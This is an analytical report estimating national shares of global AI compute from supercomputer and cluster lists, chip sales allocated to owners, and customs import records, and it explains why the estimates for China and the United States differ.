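Most of this difference comes from what each list measures. Summit's peak speed is 0.2 exaFLOP/s at 64 bits but 3.46 at 16 bits, 17 times as high, because its Nvidia V100 chips have circuits for low-precision arithmetic. Germany's SuperMUC-NG, eighth in the world in November 2018, has only ordinary Intel processors, so it counts toward Germany's share of the Top500 but not toward a count of AI chips.

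China's share in the cluster data then doubled, to about 40% at the start of 2022, the figure that Pilz and colleagues themselves doubt. (The fall to 15% came after export controls began later that year.)

The 20% starting figure is uncertain because the researchers used about 80% fewer search terms for the years before 2019 than for later years. If they missed a few Chinese clusters from 2017 or 2018, the rise would look steeper than it was.

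The end point would be too high if the dataset counted too much capacity in China or too little elsewhere. The dataset's total for China looks reasonable. It grew from 10.5 exaFLOP/s at the end of 2020 to 18.8 at the end of 2021, while IDC's estimate for the whole country grew from 75 to 155. The dataset's coverage of China therefore fell from 14% to 12%, so better coverage cannot explain why China's share went up.

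The total also depends on a few large machines. The researchers added fewer Chinese systems for 2021 and 2022 than for earlier years, probably because owners had become more secretive, but China's capacity kept rising.

### What one machine does to the share

The largest of these machines was Sunway OceanLight, the fastest system in the dataset in June 2021. Pilz and colleagues put it at 5.95 exaFLOP/s (5.95 × 10^18 FLOP/s), which is 32% of the 18.8 exaFLOP/s recorded for all of China at the end of that year.

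To see how much it matters, we first need a world total. If 18.8 exaFLOP/s was 40% of the world's recorded capacity, the total was 47 exaFLOP/s, and countries other than China had 28.2. Taking out OceanLight leaves China with 12.85 and the world with 41.05, so China's share falls to 31%. (The 40% is a rounded figure. Starting from 38% or 42% instead gives 30% or 33%.)

OceanLight therefore accounts for about 9 of the 20 percentage points by which China's share rose. It belongs in the count only if its processors are AI chips, and Pilz and colleagues were not sure about that because the processors mainly serve as CPUs. The researchers included the machine because its processors can do 16-bit arithmetic and it was one of the ten fastest systems of its time.

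There is a decent case for including it in the dataset, which is meant to record machines that could train large models. With 108,000 processors and nearly 6 exaFLOP/s at 16 bits, it might have been able to do that, however we classify its chips.

The case against seems somewhat stronger. Each OceanLight processor reaches about 55 teraFLOP/s at 16 bits, less than half the speed of the V100s in Summit, which opened in 2018. OceanLight's real performance is also unknown. Dongarra said in 2022 that the Top500 had received no benchmark results for it. LineShine's results are a reason for some caution about OceanLight's theoretical speed. Moving to lower precision made LineShine only 3.6 times as fast, while El Capitan, which has accelerators, became more than 9 times as fast.

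China's estimated share also depends on when individual machines opened. Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, was the fastest system in the dataset by June 2022, with 14.4 exaFLOP/s. If it had opened a few months earlier, China's share at the start of 2022 would have been 31% with OceanLight and 23% without it. China was also adding capacity during 2022, so its actual share may not have dropped that far when Frontier opened. Still, because one American machine can cut the share by a quarter, these estimates are a weak basis for identifying a trend.

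### Could American companies explain the rest?

Even without OceanLight, China's share rises from about 20% to 31%. Unreported clusters at American companies could explain this remaining 11-point rise. Nvidia's V100 makes up more than 90% of the dataset's installed performance between 2019 and 2021, so Google's TPUs can make up less than 10%.

If the Chinese figure without OceanLight is complete, 23 exaFLOP/s of uncounted capacity in the rest of the world would make China's share 20%. That equals only about 74,000 A100s, at 312 teraFLOP/s each in 16-bit precision, out of the 1.5 to 3 million that Nvidia probably made in all.

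The Chinese figure is also incomplete, however, so the error in China's share depends on how well the dataset covers China compared with the rest of the world. For China's true share to be 20%, the dataset would have to cover the rest of the world only about 55% as well as it covers China if we exclude OceanLight, or 38% as well if we include it.

| Assumption about the start of 2022 | China's share with OceanLight | China's share without OceanLight |
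|---|---|---|
| Recorded totals | 40% | 31% |
| Frontier already running | 31% | 23% |
| Coverage outside China half as good as in China | 25% | 19% |

A twofold difference in coverage is possible, because governments announce their machines more readily than companies do.

IDC's estimate, however, makes a Chinese share as low as 20% look doubtful. If China had 155 exaFLOP/s at the end of 2021, as IDC estimates, and this was 20% of the world total, other countries had 620 exaFLOP/s, equal to about two million A100s. That is a lot given that Nvidia had been making A100s for less than two years, even if V100s and TPUs supplied much of it. The comparison is rough because IDC's estimate probably includes chips outside large clusters.

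China's share probably rose to roughly 25% to 35%, rather than 40%. The evidence is too limited to narrow that range much, and it does not show that China was close to overtaking the United States in AI compute before export controls began.

### From public machines to company clusters

While China's share rose and fell, ownership of the world's AI clusters shifted steadily from governments to companies. Pilz and colleagues count a cluster as private if a company owns it and as public if a government or university does. A third group covers joint ownership and private projects that received more than 25% of their funding from a government. The private share of recorded capacity rose from less than 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025, while the public share fell from about 60% to about 15%.

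According to Epoch AI, public capacity grew by a factor of 1.8 a year, while private capacity grew by a factor of 2.7. Over five years, that difference would increase the ratio of private to public capacity almost eightfold. The true private share may be even higher, since the dataset probably omits more company clusters than public ones.

The reason is mostly money. A government usually builds a few large machines for research, while a large technology company may build dozens to train models and serve millions of users. The most expensive public machines in the dataset, Frontier and El Capitan, cost about $600 million each, while Colossus cost an estimated $7 billion. El Capitan has 22% of Colossus's 16-bit speed.

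This shift favored the United States, where most of the companies were. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together held 68% of the world cloud market in 2019, and American companies contributed to 338 of the 476 notable AI models in Epoch AI's database.

It did much less for countries whose strength was in public supercomputing. In November 2018 Japan had 31 systems on the Top500, France 18 and Germany 17, together 13% of the list. By March 2025 the entire European Union had under 5% of the capacity in the cluster data, and Japan and many other countries together had about another 5%. Pilz and colleagues name Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom as countries that lost importance. They do not include France, but its share must also have been small, given the EU total.

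Some of this apparent fall comes from switching between two lists. Within the cluster data alone, countries other than the United States and China held about 10% at the start of 2019 and about 10% in March 2025. Because those figures are rounded, the combined share could have fallen by a few points. Germany and Japan could also have lost share while other countries gained enough to make up for it. Both countries have gained systems on the Top500, partly because so many Chinese machines dropped off. By June 2026, Japan had 44 systems and Germany 41.

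## Chip sales divided among owners

Companies own most large AI clusters and announce only some of them, but chipmakers have to report their revenue to investors. A second way to estimate national shares is to use this revenue to work out how many chips each maker has sold, then divide those chips among the buyers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) uses this method and estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The figure leaves out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

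### From revenue to chips

Nvidia makes most of the world's AI chips. It reports its data-center revenue every quarter, separating computing products from networking. To estimate how many chips Nvidia sold, Epoch AI's *Methodology* starts with the computing revenue and subtracts 1–5% for software and cloud services. It then splits the rest among chip models, mostly using what Nvidia's executives say on earnings calls, and divides each model's revenue by its average price.

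In the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, for example, Nvidia's computing revenue was $102.3 billion. The H100 and the H200, an H100 with more memory, brought in about 80% of that. At an average price of about $28,200, that is roughly 2.8 million chips. The full model gives about 2.7 million for calendar year 2024.

Chip prices are uncertain. Reported prices for the H100 range from $20,000 to $40,000, partly because some include the server around the chip. The model therefore repeatedly draws prices and other inputs at random from plausible ranges and takes the median result. For most of the 90% ranges on Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* page, the top is about twice the bottom.

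Nvidia has provided one good check on the model. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million H100s and H200s and 3 million of the newer Blackwell chips, not counting China. (His slide listed 6 million Blackwells because it counted the two pieces of silicon in each chip separately.) The model's estimates are 4.3 million and 2.54 million. A Blackwell equals about 2.5 H100s, so using Huang's numbers would add as much as 850,000 H100e to the world total and lower China's share by about a quarter of a percentage point.

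Google's TPUs need a different approach, because Google buys them from the chip company Broadcom, which helps design them and arranges their manufacture. Broadcom's revenue from AI chips and networking was $12.2 billion in its 2024 fiscal year, and 65–70% of it came from custom chips. Meta accounted for about $1 billion of the custom chip revenue, which leaves $7–7.5 billion from Google. To get a price, Epoch AI estimates what a TPU costs to make and adds Broadcom's profit margin, which is probably around 60%. A TPU v6e that costs $1,600–1,900 to make would then sell for a little over $4,000.

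The main evidence for Amazon is its February 2026 statement that it had over 1.4 million of its Trainium2 chips. The analysts relied entirely on outside estimates for Huawei. They settled on about 450,000 Ascend chips for 2024 (180,000 H100e) and 800,000 for 2025 (530,000 H100e).

The chip makers in the dataset probably supply more than 90% of the world's AI compute. The dataset leaves out chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves, and chips from Intel and several startups. The sales data include the Chinese designer Cambricon, but the ownership figures do not. Cambricon sold about 135,000 AI chips in 2024 and 2025, equal to only 35,000 H100e, so adding them would raise China's share by less than 0.2 percentage points.

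### From chips to owners

Nvidia does not publish the names of its final customers, but it says that large cloud companies account for about half of its data-center revenue. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip owners uses analysts' estimates to divide that half among those companies.

Bloomberg analysts estimated that Microsoft's purchases made up 19% of Nvidia's total revenue. The research firm Omdia counted chips instead, and estimated that Microsoft bought 485,000 of the roughly 1.2 million that the five largest American buyers purchased in 2024. If those five supplied 45% of Nvidia's revenue, Microsoft's share by that count was 18%. Epoch AI settled on 19%.

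That is a share of all Nvidia's revenue, including gaming chips, which Microsoft presumably does not buy in large numbers. Data-center products brought in about 88% of the total in 2024, so Microsoft's share of data-center revenue was higher:

19% / 0.88 = 21.6%

The published figure is 21%, which is what we get from the unrounded average of the two estimates, 18.6%.

A share of revenue is still not quite a share of chips, because the largest buyers pay about 5–10% less per server than smaller cloud companies do. If the large buyers make up a fraction *h* of the market and get a discount *d*, each dollar they spend buys more chips than the average dollar by a factor of

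(1 − *hd*) / (1 − *d*)

With *h* at 50%, the factor is 1.03 to 1.06. Multiplying Microsoft's 21% share of the 2.7 million H100s and H200s sold in 2024 by this factor gives about 590,000 chips. This is a fifth more than Omdia's figure, mainly because Omdia's estimate of Nvidia's total sales is lower.

Capital spending provides a rough check on these shares. A 21% share for Microsoft implies that about 30% of its 2024 capital spending went to Nvidia, which is plausible. The same check led the analysts to raise Meta's 2025 share from 11% to about 13%, because at 11% the fraction of Meta's capital spending going to Nvidia would have fallen during an AI boom. But a separate calculation that estimates chip purchases from capital spending gives only 18% for Microsoft and 11% for Meta in 2025, so each company's share is uncertain by a few percentage points.

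The other allocations are simpler:

- Google and Amazon get all the chips they designed for themselves, since neither had delivered any to outside buyers by the end of 2025.
- Meta and Microsoft get most of AMD's chips, on the basis of Omdia's estimates for 2024.
- xAI gets the capacity of its two large sites in the Memphis area.
- CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia chips, gets a total calculated from the chip numbers and electric power in its financial reports.
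- Chinese companies get all of Huawei's chips, the chips that Nvidia and AMD designed for China, and 10–20% of the A100s that Nvidia sold before export controls began.

China's legally purchased Nvidia chips come to about 400,000 H100e. Huawei's chips from 2024 and 2025 add 710,000, for a total of 1.11 million. The world total was about 20 million, so China's share was about 5.5%. AMD's sales to China were too small to change that share much.

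### Who owned what at the end of 2025

Most of the world's AI compute belongs to hyperscalers, the companies with the largest data-center businesses. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

| Owner | H100-equivalents | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|
| Five US hyperscalers | about 14 million | 71% |
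| – Google alone | about 5 million | about 25% |
| – Meta alone | 2.3 million | about 12% |
| Chinese companies | about 1.1 million | just over 5% |
| CoreWeave | 850,000 | about 4% |
| xAI | 550,000 | about 3% |
| Tesla | 120,000 | under 1% |
| All others | about 3 million | about 16% |

The figure for Meta and the world total of 20 million come from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The shares for Meta and the smaller owners are each owner's figure divided by that total.

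Google leads because of its TPUs, which account for almost 4 million (range 3.1 to 4.5 million) of its 5 million H100e. All Chinese companies combined own less than a quarter as much compute as Google.

Companies that only rent chips do not appear in the table. OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025, more than all Chinese companies owned, but that capacity counts toward cloud companies such as Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave.

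A newsletter from Epoch AI puts the five hyperscalers' share at about two-thirds instead of 71%, probably because of a double-counting error. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) for chip owners, the dataset counted some of Oracle's Nvidia chips a second time under "Other" until 15 April 2026, which made the world total about 1 million H100e too high. The five companies' 14.2 million H100e are 71% of the corrected total of 20 million, but about 68% of the earlier 21 million.

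As of late November 2026, the published ownership shares ended with the fourth quarter of 2025. More recent sales data show how quickly those shares could change. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom shipped TPUs equal to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, or half the TPU capacity that Google owned at the end of 2025.

The AI company Anthropic has ordered $21 billion worth of Google's new TPUs, and Epoch AI expected in April that Anthropic would receive 10–20% of the year's production. Because Anthropic will own these chips instead of Google, they will lower the hyperscalers' share of the world total without lowering the American share.

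### Why 71% is not the American share

The 71% covers only five American companies. Adding CoreWeave, xAI and Tesla brings the American ownership share to about 79%. The true figure must be higher, because American companies also own some of the remaining 16%. If they owned all of it, the share would be about 94%.

But "Other" also contains the chips of every country except the United States and China. A large part of it belongs to neoclouds, smaller companies that specialize in renting out AI chips, and many of these are not American. Nvidia also got 15% of its data-center revenue in 2025 from "sovereign AI", its term for projects that build up a country's own computing capacity. It says these customers are mainly in Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom. They probably bought more than 1 million H100e that year, or at least 5% of the world total, which lowers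 the upper limit for the American share to about 89%.

The American share would be lower if chips were counted by location, because that count leaves out the chips that American companies keep abroad. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, provide the best evidence on the size of this difference. They searched public sources for data centers outside the United States and found 775 existing or planned projects in 123 countries, worth a combined $360 billion. They tried to identify each project's operator, the company that runs the site or provides cloud services from it.

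American companies operate 18% of the projects, but these tend to be more expensive and make up 48% of the total value. Among projects with a reported AI use, the American share is 27% by number and 56% by value. Chinese companies operating outside China account for 1% of the total value and almost none of the value of AI projects, which supports the view that China's share should be similar whether counted by owner or by location.

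We can combine these results with location data from Epoch AI, which estimates from customs records that 72% of AI compute is in the United States, about 10% is in China, and the remaining 18% is elsewhere.

| American share of compute outside the US and China | World compute that US companies own abroad | US ownership share |
|---|---|---|
| 48% (all projects) | 9% | 81% |
| 56% (AI projects) | 10% | 82% |
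| 75% (only projects with a known operator) | 14% | 86% |

All three results fall between the sales-data estimates of 79% and 89%, so the American ownership share is probably between 80% and 90%. That is about 10 percentage points, or slightly more, above the location share. The calculation treats China separately because American companies own few AI chips there and the review found little investment in China.

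The review is a rough guide to who owns AI chips, because an operator may own the building while its customers own the chips inside. Its investment values also include land and construction, and its data end in the third quarter of 2024. The review could not identify an operator for 36% of the value, and suggests that many of the projects without one may be planned sites that do not have a named operator yet.

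Richardson and colleagues estimate that the US government could reach 76% of the world's computing through American law. They started from an outside estimate that 54% of data-center capacity is in the United States, then added 48% of the other 46%. Using the figure for AI projects gives 80%. Both estimates are lower than most of the shares in the table because the 54% describes large data centers in general, and AI chips are more concentrated in the United States.

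### Why the cluster count gives China three times as much

China has 15% of the compute in Pilz and colleagues' count of known clusters, almost three times its share in the ownership data. A likely reason is that the cluster count covers under 4% of Google's TPUs, which supply about a fifth of the world's compute in the sales data. Leaving out the rest makes every other owner's share larger.

But the missing TPUs explain only a small part of the difference, and the unit and the date matter more. Excluding TPUs from the sales data would raise China's share at the end of 2025 from 5.5% to 7%.

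The 15% is China's share measured by 16-bit speed. Measured in H100-equivalents, its share of the same clusters is only about 10%. The cluster count is also as of March 2025, and the world's stock of AI compute tripled that year.

We estimate that China owned roughly 8% of the world's 6.7 million H100e at the end of 2024. Huawei's chips accounted for 180,000 H100e and Nvidia's for about 340,000, after subtracting the H20s that Nvidia sold in China in early 2025. If TPUs made up 10–20% of the world total, China's share of the remaining compute was 9–10%.

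| Measure | Date | China's share |
|---|---|---|
| Known clusters, 16-bit speed | March 2025 | 15% |
| Known clusters, H100e | March 2025 | about 10% |
| Chip owners without TPUs, H100e | end of 2024 | 9–10% |
| Chip owners, H100e | end of 2024 | about 8% |
| Chip owners, H100e | end of 2025 | just over 5% |

When the two methods use the same unit and date and treat TPUs the same way, their estimates nearly agree. Some of this agreement may be luck. The cluster count also misses almost all of China's H20s and could include smuggled chips that the ownership data leave out. Still, the adjusted comparison makes the 15% and 5% figures look much less contradictory.

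### How far the 5% could be off

The table shows what happens to China's 5.5% if we change one assumption at a time.

| Change in assumption | China's share |
|---|---|
| Lowest estimate of Huawei's 2025 production | about 4% |
| All chips sold before 2024 no longer work | about 5% |
| Chips take three months to install | about 6% |
| Chips take six months to install | about 7% |
| Huawei's 910C is no faster at 8 bits than at 16 | about 4% |
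| The 910C performs 60% as well as an H100 | about 5% |

The method relies heavily on outside analysts, who often do not publish their methods and sometimes disagree widely. For Huawei's production in 2025, the US Commerce Department estimated 200,000 Ascend chips and SemiAnalysis about 800,000. Epoch AI stays close to the SemiAnalysis estimate because SemiAnalysis's work is more detailed, and suggests that the lower figure may cover only chips made entirely within China's supply chain.

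Past corrections also show how large the errors can be. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) for chip sales records two large corrections from early 2026. The estimate of Amazon's Trainium2 chips fell from 2.5 million to 1.4 million after Amazon published its own number, and the estimated capacity of Google's TPUs rose by 36%. The Amazon cut alone equals about 730,000 H100e, two-thirds of what Chinese companies own in the dataset. Neither correction changed China's share much, because Amazon and Google are American and the world total is so large.

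The dataset does not subtract retired chips, but this has little effect on China's share, even though China bought a larger part of its Nvidia chips early than other countries did. Chips sold before 2024 make up only about a tenth of the world total, so removing all of them would lower China's share by less than half a percentage point.

Installation delays matter more. If chips take three months to start running, about 16 million of the 20 million H100e sold were in use at the end of 2025. If they take six months, about 12 million were. China's share of working chips would then be higher than its share of sales, because its purchases were growing more slowly than other countries'. This assumes the same delay in every country and steady production at Huawei during 2025. The analysts also assume that Huawei sold every Ascend chip it made, but some could be unsold.

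The dataset counts chips at their rated speed, which probably overstates the computing power of Huawei's chips. The 910C, Huawei's newest chip in the data, accounts for 500,000 of China's 1.11 million H100e, but Huawei has not published its 8-bit speed. Epoch AI assumes that the 910C, like the older 910B, is twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, which makes each one worth almost 0.8 of an H100. Using the DeepSeek researchers' figure of 60% of an H100 instead would lower China's total by about 110,000 H100e.

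## Customs records of AI chip imports

Almost every advanced AI chip crosses a border before it is used, because factories in Taiwan do nearly all of the packaging, which joins the finished silicon to its memory. The newest estimate of national shares uses customs records of these crossings. Lucio Melito and Isabel Juniewicz introduced it in October 2026 as the AI Chip Imports explorer, a public database last updated on 12 November. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China makes itself, which leaves about 18% for all other countries.

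The American share has been rising. A Taiwanese news report, 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, puts it at 78% of the compute added in the first half of 2026. It also gives China about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, against 10% by computing power. If both figures are right, the average chip in China is about half as fast as the average chip elsewhere. 何 attributes the gap to export controls and to China's reliance on weaker models. (The report wrongly describes Epoch AI as part of the University of Washington, so the 78% and 18% deserve a little less trust than the two shares that Epoch AI published itself.)

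Epoch AI describes the database as an estimate from global customs data and domestic production data, and 何 adds that it uses Taiwan's near-monopoly on packaging. The steps below illustrate how to estimate national shares from such data, but they are not Epoch AI's own calculations. They use official trade statistics, mainly a series on AI-related imports by de Soyres and colleagues at the Federal Reserve.

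### Which customs codes contain AI chips

Customs offices classify goods with the Harmonized System (HS), an international list of product codes whose first six digits mean the same thing in every country. No six-digit code is reserved for AI chips. De Soyres and colleagues add up three codes that include them:

- 8471.50 covers processing units, including most servers.
- 8471.80 covers other units of computers.
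- 8473.30 covers computer parts and accessories.

A GPU can fall under any of the three codes, depending on whether it is shipped inside a server, on a card or as a part. The Federal Reserve economists warn that their total may be too high, because the codes also cover ordinary computer equipment, or too low, because some AI products have other codes.

Another code, 8542.31, covers bare processors and controllers, but it mostly shows where companies trade chips and build them into products. OEC's *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows*, a page on a trade-data site, puts world imports under this code at $304 billion in 2023. Hong Kong, China, Singapore and South Korea took more than half.

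The United States imports few chips as separate components. It uses about a quarter of the world's chips of all kinds but reported only $40 billion of chip imports in 2023, 3% of the world total, according to *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025) by AEI, a US think tank. Those imports and domestic production together account for only half of American use. Most of the rest presumably arrives inside finished products, usually servers in the case of AI chips.

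The Federal Reserve series is therefore a better starting point, but its raw shares look nothing like the explorer's.

| Period | World imports | United States | China and Hong Kong | European Union | Mexico |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $278 billion | 29% | 24% | 10% | 6% |
| 2023 | $249 billion | 30% | 23% | 12% | 5% |
| 2024 | $393 billion | 32% | 25% | 9% | 5% |
| January–July 2025 | $322 billion | 40% | 25% | 8% | 6% |

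Over the whole period, the United States received 33% of these imports by value, and China and Hong Kong received 24%. To estimate shares of AI compute from these figures, an analyst has to exclude ordinary computers, avoid counting the same chip at several borders, and adjust for differences in how much computing power a dollar buys. All three corrections should raise the American share relative to China's.

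### Separating AI servers from ordinary computers

Nvidia sold about $102 billion of computing products in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025. World imports in the Federal Reserve series were almost four times as large in 2024, so most of those imports were either other equipment or the same equipment counted again when it crossed another border.

More detailed product codes help, and many countries add their own digits to the six international ones. US records use ten digits in total. *Trade in AI-Related Products* (Waugh, 2026), a staff report from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, uses a language model to decide which ten-digit codes cover products for building and running AI infrastructure. By this classification, AI-related products made up 23% of US imports in 2025. Imports of these products grew by 73% from 2023 to 2025, while all other imports grew by 3%.

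This works well for one country but is harder to extend to the world, because the extra digits differ from country to country. Waugh's category also includes much more than chips.

Where customs offices publish quantities as well as values, a very high value per unit also suggests AI hardware. A typical AI server contains eight accelerators at around $50,000 each, according to Tom's Hardware, so its chips alone cost about $400,000, far more than an entire ordinary server.

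A cruder method treats imports in an earlier year as the normal level for ordinary equipment and counts everything above that level as AI. If the baseline is the 2023 monthly average, about $145 billion of the $322 billion that the world imported in the first seven months of 2025 was normal trade, and $177 billion was extra. The United States received 49% of the extra imports, compared with 40% of total imports, and China and Hong Kong received 26% of the extra.

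That 26% is almost certainly too high. From January 2024 to April 2025, China and Hong Kong imported about $69 billion more under the three codes than they would have at the 2023 rate. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, the main AI chip it could legally buy, between the chip's introduction in 2024 and the US restriction in April 2025. The H20s account for only about a quarter of the increase. Some of the rest may be smuggled chips. Much of it may be parts that Chinese factories build into exports, or goods counted in both Hong Kong and the mainland.

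### Removing re-exports

Imports show where a chip arrived, which may not be where it stays. For a chip that passes through several countries, gross trade figures add one import at each border. The correction for each country is

*chips kept* = *imports* − *exports* + *domestic production*

Suppose Taiwan exports 100 chips, with 45 going to the United States, 35 to Mexico and 20 to Singapore. Mexican factories build their chips into servers, and 32 of those chips go on to the United States. Singapore sends 15 of its chips on to Malaysia.

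| Country | Chips imported | Share of gross imports | Chips kept | Share of chips kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 77 | 52% | 77 | 77% |
| Mexico | 35 | 24% | 3 | 3% |
| Singapore | 20 | 14% | 5 | 5% |
| Malaysia | 15 | 10% | 15 | 15% |
| Total | 147 | 100% | 100 | 100% |

The 100 chips produce 147 recorded imports. Subtracting exports brings the total back to 100 and raises the American share from 52% to 77%. Taiwan packages almost all advanced AI chips, so its exports provide a check on the result. The chips that countries keep should add up to roughly what Taiwan shipped, plus the few made elsewhere.

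Waugh finds that Mexico and Taiwan together account for about half of US trade in AI-related products, and that Mexico is an important market for US exports as well as a source of imports. A chip can therefore enter the United States from Taiwan, leave for a Mexican factory and come back in a server. The chip would then appear twice in US import records, so an analyst has to subtract the export to Mexico.

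Dollar values make it difficult to estimate how many chips a country kept by subtracting exports from imports. If Mexico imports $30 billion of chips and exports $36 billion of servers containing them, the result is negative, because the servers' price also includes memory, power supplies and the assembler's profit. Analysts have to convert both flows into numbers of chips before subtracting.

Data on trade through Hong Kong need a further correction. UN statistics treat Hong Kong and mainland China as separate customs areas, as AEI notes, so they count a chip re-exported from Hong Kong to Shenzhen twice in world exports.

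### Two records of the same shipment

Both the exporting and the importing country usually record a shipment, and the two records can differ. De Soyres and colleagues compare Taiwan's exports to the United States with American imports from Taiwan. Their monthly figures for 2024 add up as follows:

| Code | American record | Taiwanese record |
|---|---|---|
| 8471.50 (processing units) | $15.9 billion | $15.9 billion |
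| 8471.80 (other units) | $6.7 billion | $31.8 billion |
| 8473.30 (parts and accessories) | $25.0 billion | $6.8 billion |
| Total | $47.6 billion | $54.5 billion |

The two countries' figures for processing units match almost exactly, but their figures for the other two codes are nearly swapped. This is probably because Taiwanese exporters declare many GPU cards and boards as "other units", while American importers declare them as parts.

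Taiwan's records show almost five times as much trade under code 8471.80 as the American records do. Adding the three codes together removes most of the gap, though Taiwan's total for 2024 is still 15% higher. In the first seven months of 2025, the two totals were within 4% of each other.

Declarations can also change suddenly. Taiwan's recorded exports of parts to the United States rose from $1.0 billion in June 2025 to $4.8 billion in July, while American imports under the same code fell slightly. The increase looks more like a change in how exporters classified goods than a surge in shipments.

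### From dollars to computing power

The next step is to divide the value of the chips by the price of a unit of compute. The result depends heavily on which chips a country buys.

| Chip | Approximate price | H100-equivalents per chip | H100-equivalents per $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell (B200) | $50,000 | 2.5 | 50,000 |
| H100 | $28,200 | 1 | 35,000 |
| H20 | $12,000 | 0.15 | 12,000 |

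The Blackwell price is from Tom's Hardware, and the H100 price is the average in Epoch AI's sales data. The H20 row is calculated from the estimate in *Diversion and resale* that China's $18 billion of H20s equaled about 220,000 H100s. A dollar spent on Blackwells therefore bought about four times as much compute as a dollar spent on H20s. If one country imports $10 billion of Blackwells and another imports $10 billion of H20s, their imports are equal in value, but the first country gets about 80% of the combined compute.

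These differences also distort comparisons over time. When buyers move from H100s to Blackwells, the same spending buys over 40% more compute. An analyst who kept using the H100's price would underestimate the compute imported by the countries that moved first. Customs records may not identify the chip model, so the analyst has to estimate the mix of models from other evidence, such as company sales.

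The declared value of a server covers everything in it, so it also depends on the prices of other components. *China claims chip exports nearly doubled to $177 billion* (James, 2026) reports that the value of China's chip exports rose 96% in the first half of 2026, partly because memory prices had surged. Most of those exports are cheap chips with little connection to AI, but AI servers also contain a lot of memory, so higher memory prices would raise their declared value without adding computing power.

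### Adding chips that never cross a border

Import records don't include chips that a country both makes and uses. In China, these are mainly Huawei's Ascend chips. In Epoch AI's sales data, Huawei's production in 2024 and 2025 was 710,000 H100-equivalents, or about 3.5% of the world total of 20 million at the end of 2025. If the explorer uses similar numbers, domestic chips make up roughly a third of China's 10% share, and imports make up the rest.

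The domestic part is unlikely to be much larger for 2026, when Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia alone.

This step brings back the sales method's uncertainty about how many chips Huawei makes. It can also cause double counting. Huawei relies partly on foreign memory, for example, so an analyst who counts imported components as AI hardware and then adds the finished Ascend chips counts that memory twice.

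Taiwan also needs a separate estimate, because chips that go straight from a Taiwanese packaging plant to a Taiwanese data center appear in neither export nor import records.

### What customs records add

This method's main advantage is that it does not depend on anyone announcing a cluster. Google's TPUs are the clearest example. The count of known clusters includes under 4% of them, but a TPU packaged in Taiwan has to pass through customs to reach Iowa or Finland. Epoch AI's newer list of large data centers is also incomplete. It covered about 27% of the world's deployed AI compute in July 2026, according to *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026), and still less than half by September.

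Customs records also measure directly where chips are located, while the sales data only identify who owns them. This is probably the main reason the explorer puts the United States' share at 72%, while its ownership share is between 80% and 90%.

Most large trading countries publish customs records monthly, so the records can show a change in direction within a few months. In the Federal Reserve series, the American share of imports rose from 33% in January 2025 to 49% in July. Some of that rise may reflect ordinary equipment or the timing of a few large shipments, but it fits the explorer's finding that the American share has been growing.

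### Transit hubs and false declarations

Subtracting re-exports from a country's imports works only if somebody reports them. A chip that enters Singapore or Malaysia legally and leaves without a truthful export declaration stays in that country's total, even if it is running in Shenzhen.

According to C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, the Singapore company Megaspeed imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware from 2022 to 2025, and its ultimate owners may have ties to China. Import data alone cannot show whether such hardware stayed in Southeast Asia.

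False declarations can also begin in Taiwan, where most of the chips are first shipped. In May 2026, prosecutors there said they were investigating servers with high-end Nvidia chips that exporters had sent to Hong Kong, Macau and mainland China despite American restrictions, according to Digital Journal's *Taiwan raids tech firms in China AI chip smuggling probe* (2026). If an exporter declares a false destination, Taiwan's records list the servers under the wrong country.

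China's estimated share depends on whether the estimate uses exporters' or importers' records. A smuggler has to deceive the exporting country, but selling these chips is legal within China, so a Chinese importer has less reason to hide them. Juniewicz found this pattern in Malaysia's trade with China, where Chinese customs recorded far more servers arriving from Malaysia than Malaysian customs recorded leaving for China. An estimate based on Chinese import records would assign those servers to China, while one based on Malaysian export records would leave most of them in Malaysia.

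Epoch AI's central estimate in *Diversion and resale* is that smugglers had brought chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about 3% of the world's compute. The ownership data exclude smuggled chips and give China 5.5%, so adding them raises its share to about 9%. That is close to the explorer's 10%, which suggests that the explorer counts at least some smuggled chips. The evidence is weak, though, because ordinary equipment mistaken for AI servers could raise China's share by the same amount.

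### Why a total since 2022 is not the current stock

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the 72% as the share of global compute that "has landed" in the United States since 2022. It is a total of arrivals over more than four years, so it can differ from the share of chips running today.

Leaving out earlier chips makes almost no difference. If capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, as Emberson estimates, chips installed by the start of 2022 would make up less than 1% of the stock in mid-2026. Chips that have since failed or been retired matter little for the same reason.

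The larger difference is between the United States' share of all accumulated compute, 72%, and its share of new compute, 78%. At growth of 2.6 to 3.3 times a year, between 38% and 45% of the compute in place in mid-2026 had arrived since January. If the explorer's total runs to mid-2026 and the United States received 78% of the compute added in those six months, its share of earlier compute was only about 66–69%. If it kept receiving 78%, its cumulative share would reach 74–75% by the end of December. The 78% is the better guide to where new chips are going, and the 72% to what each country has accumulated.

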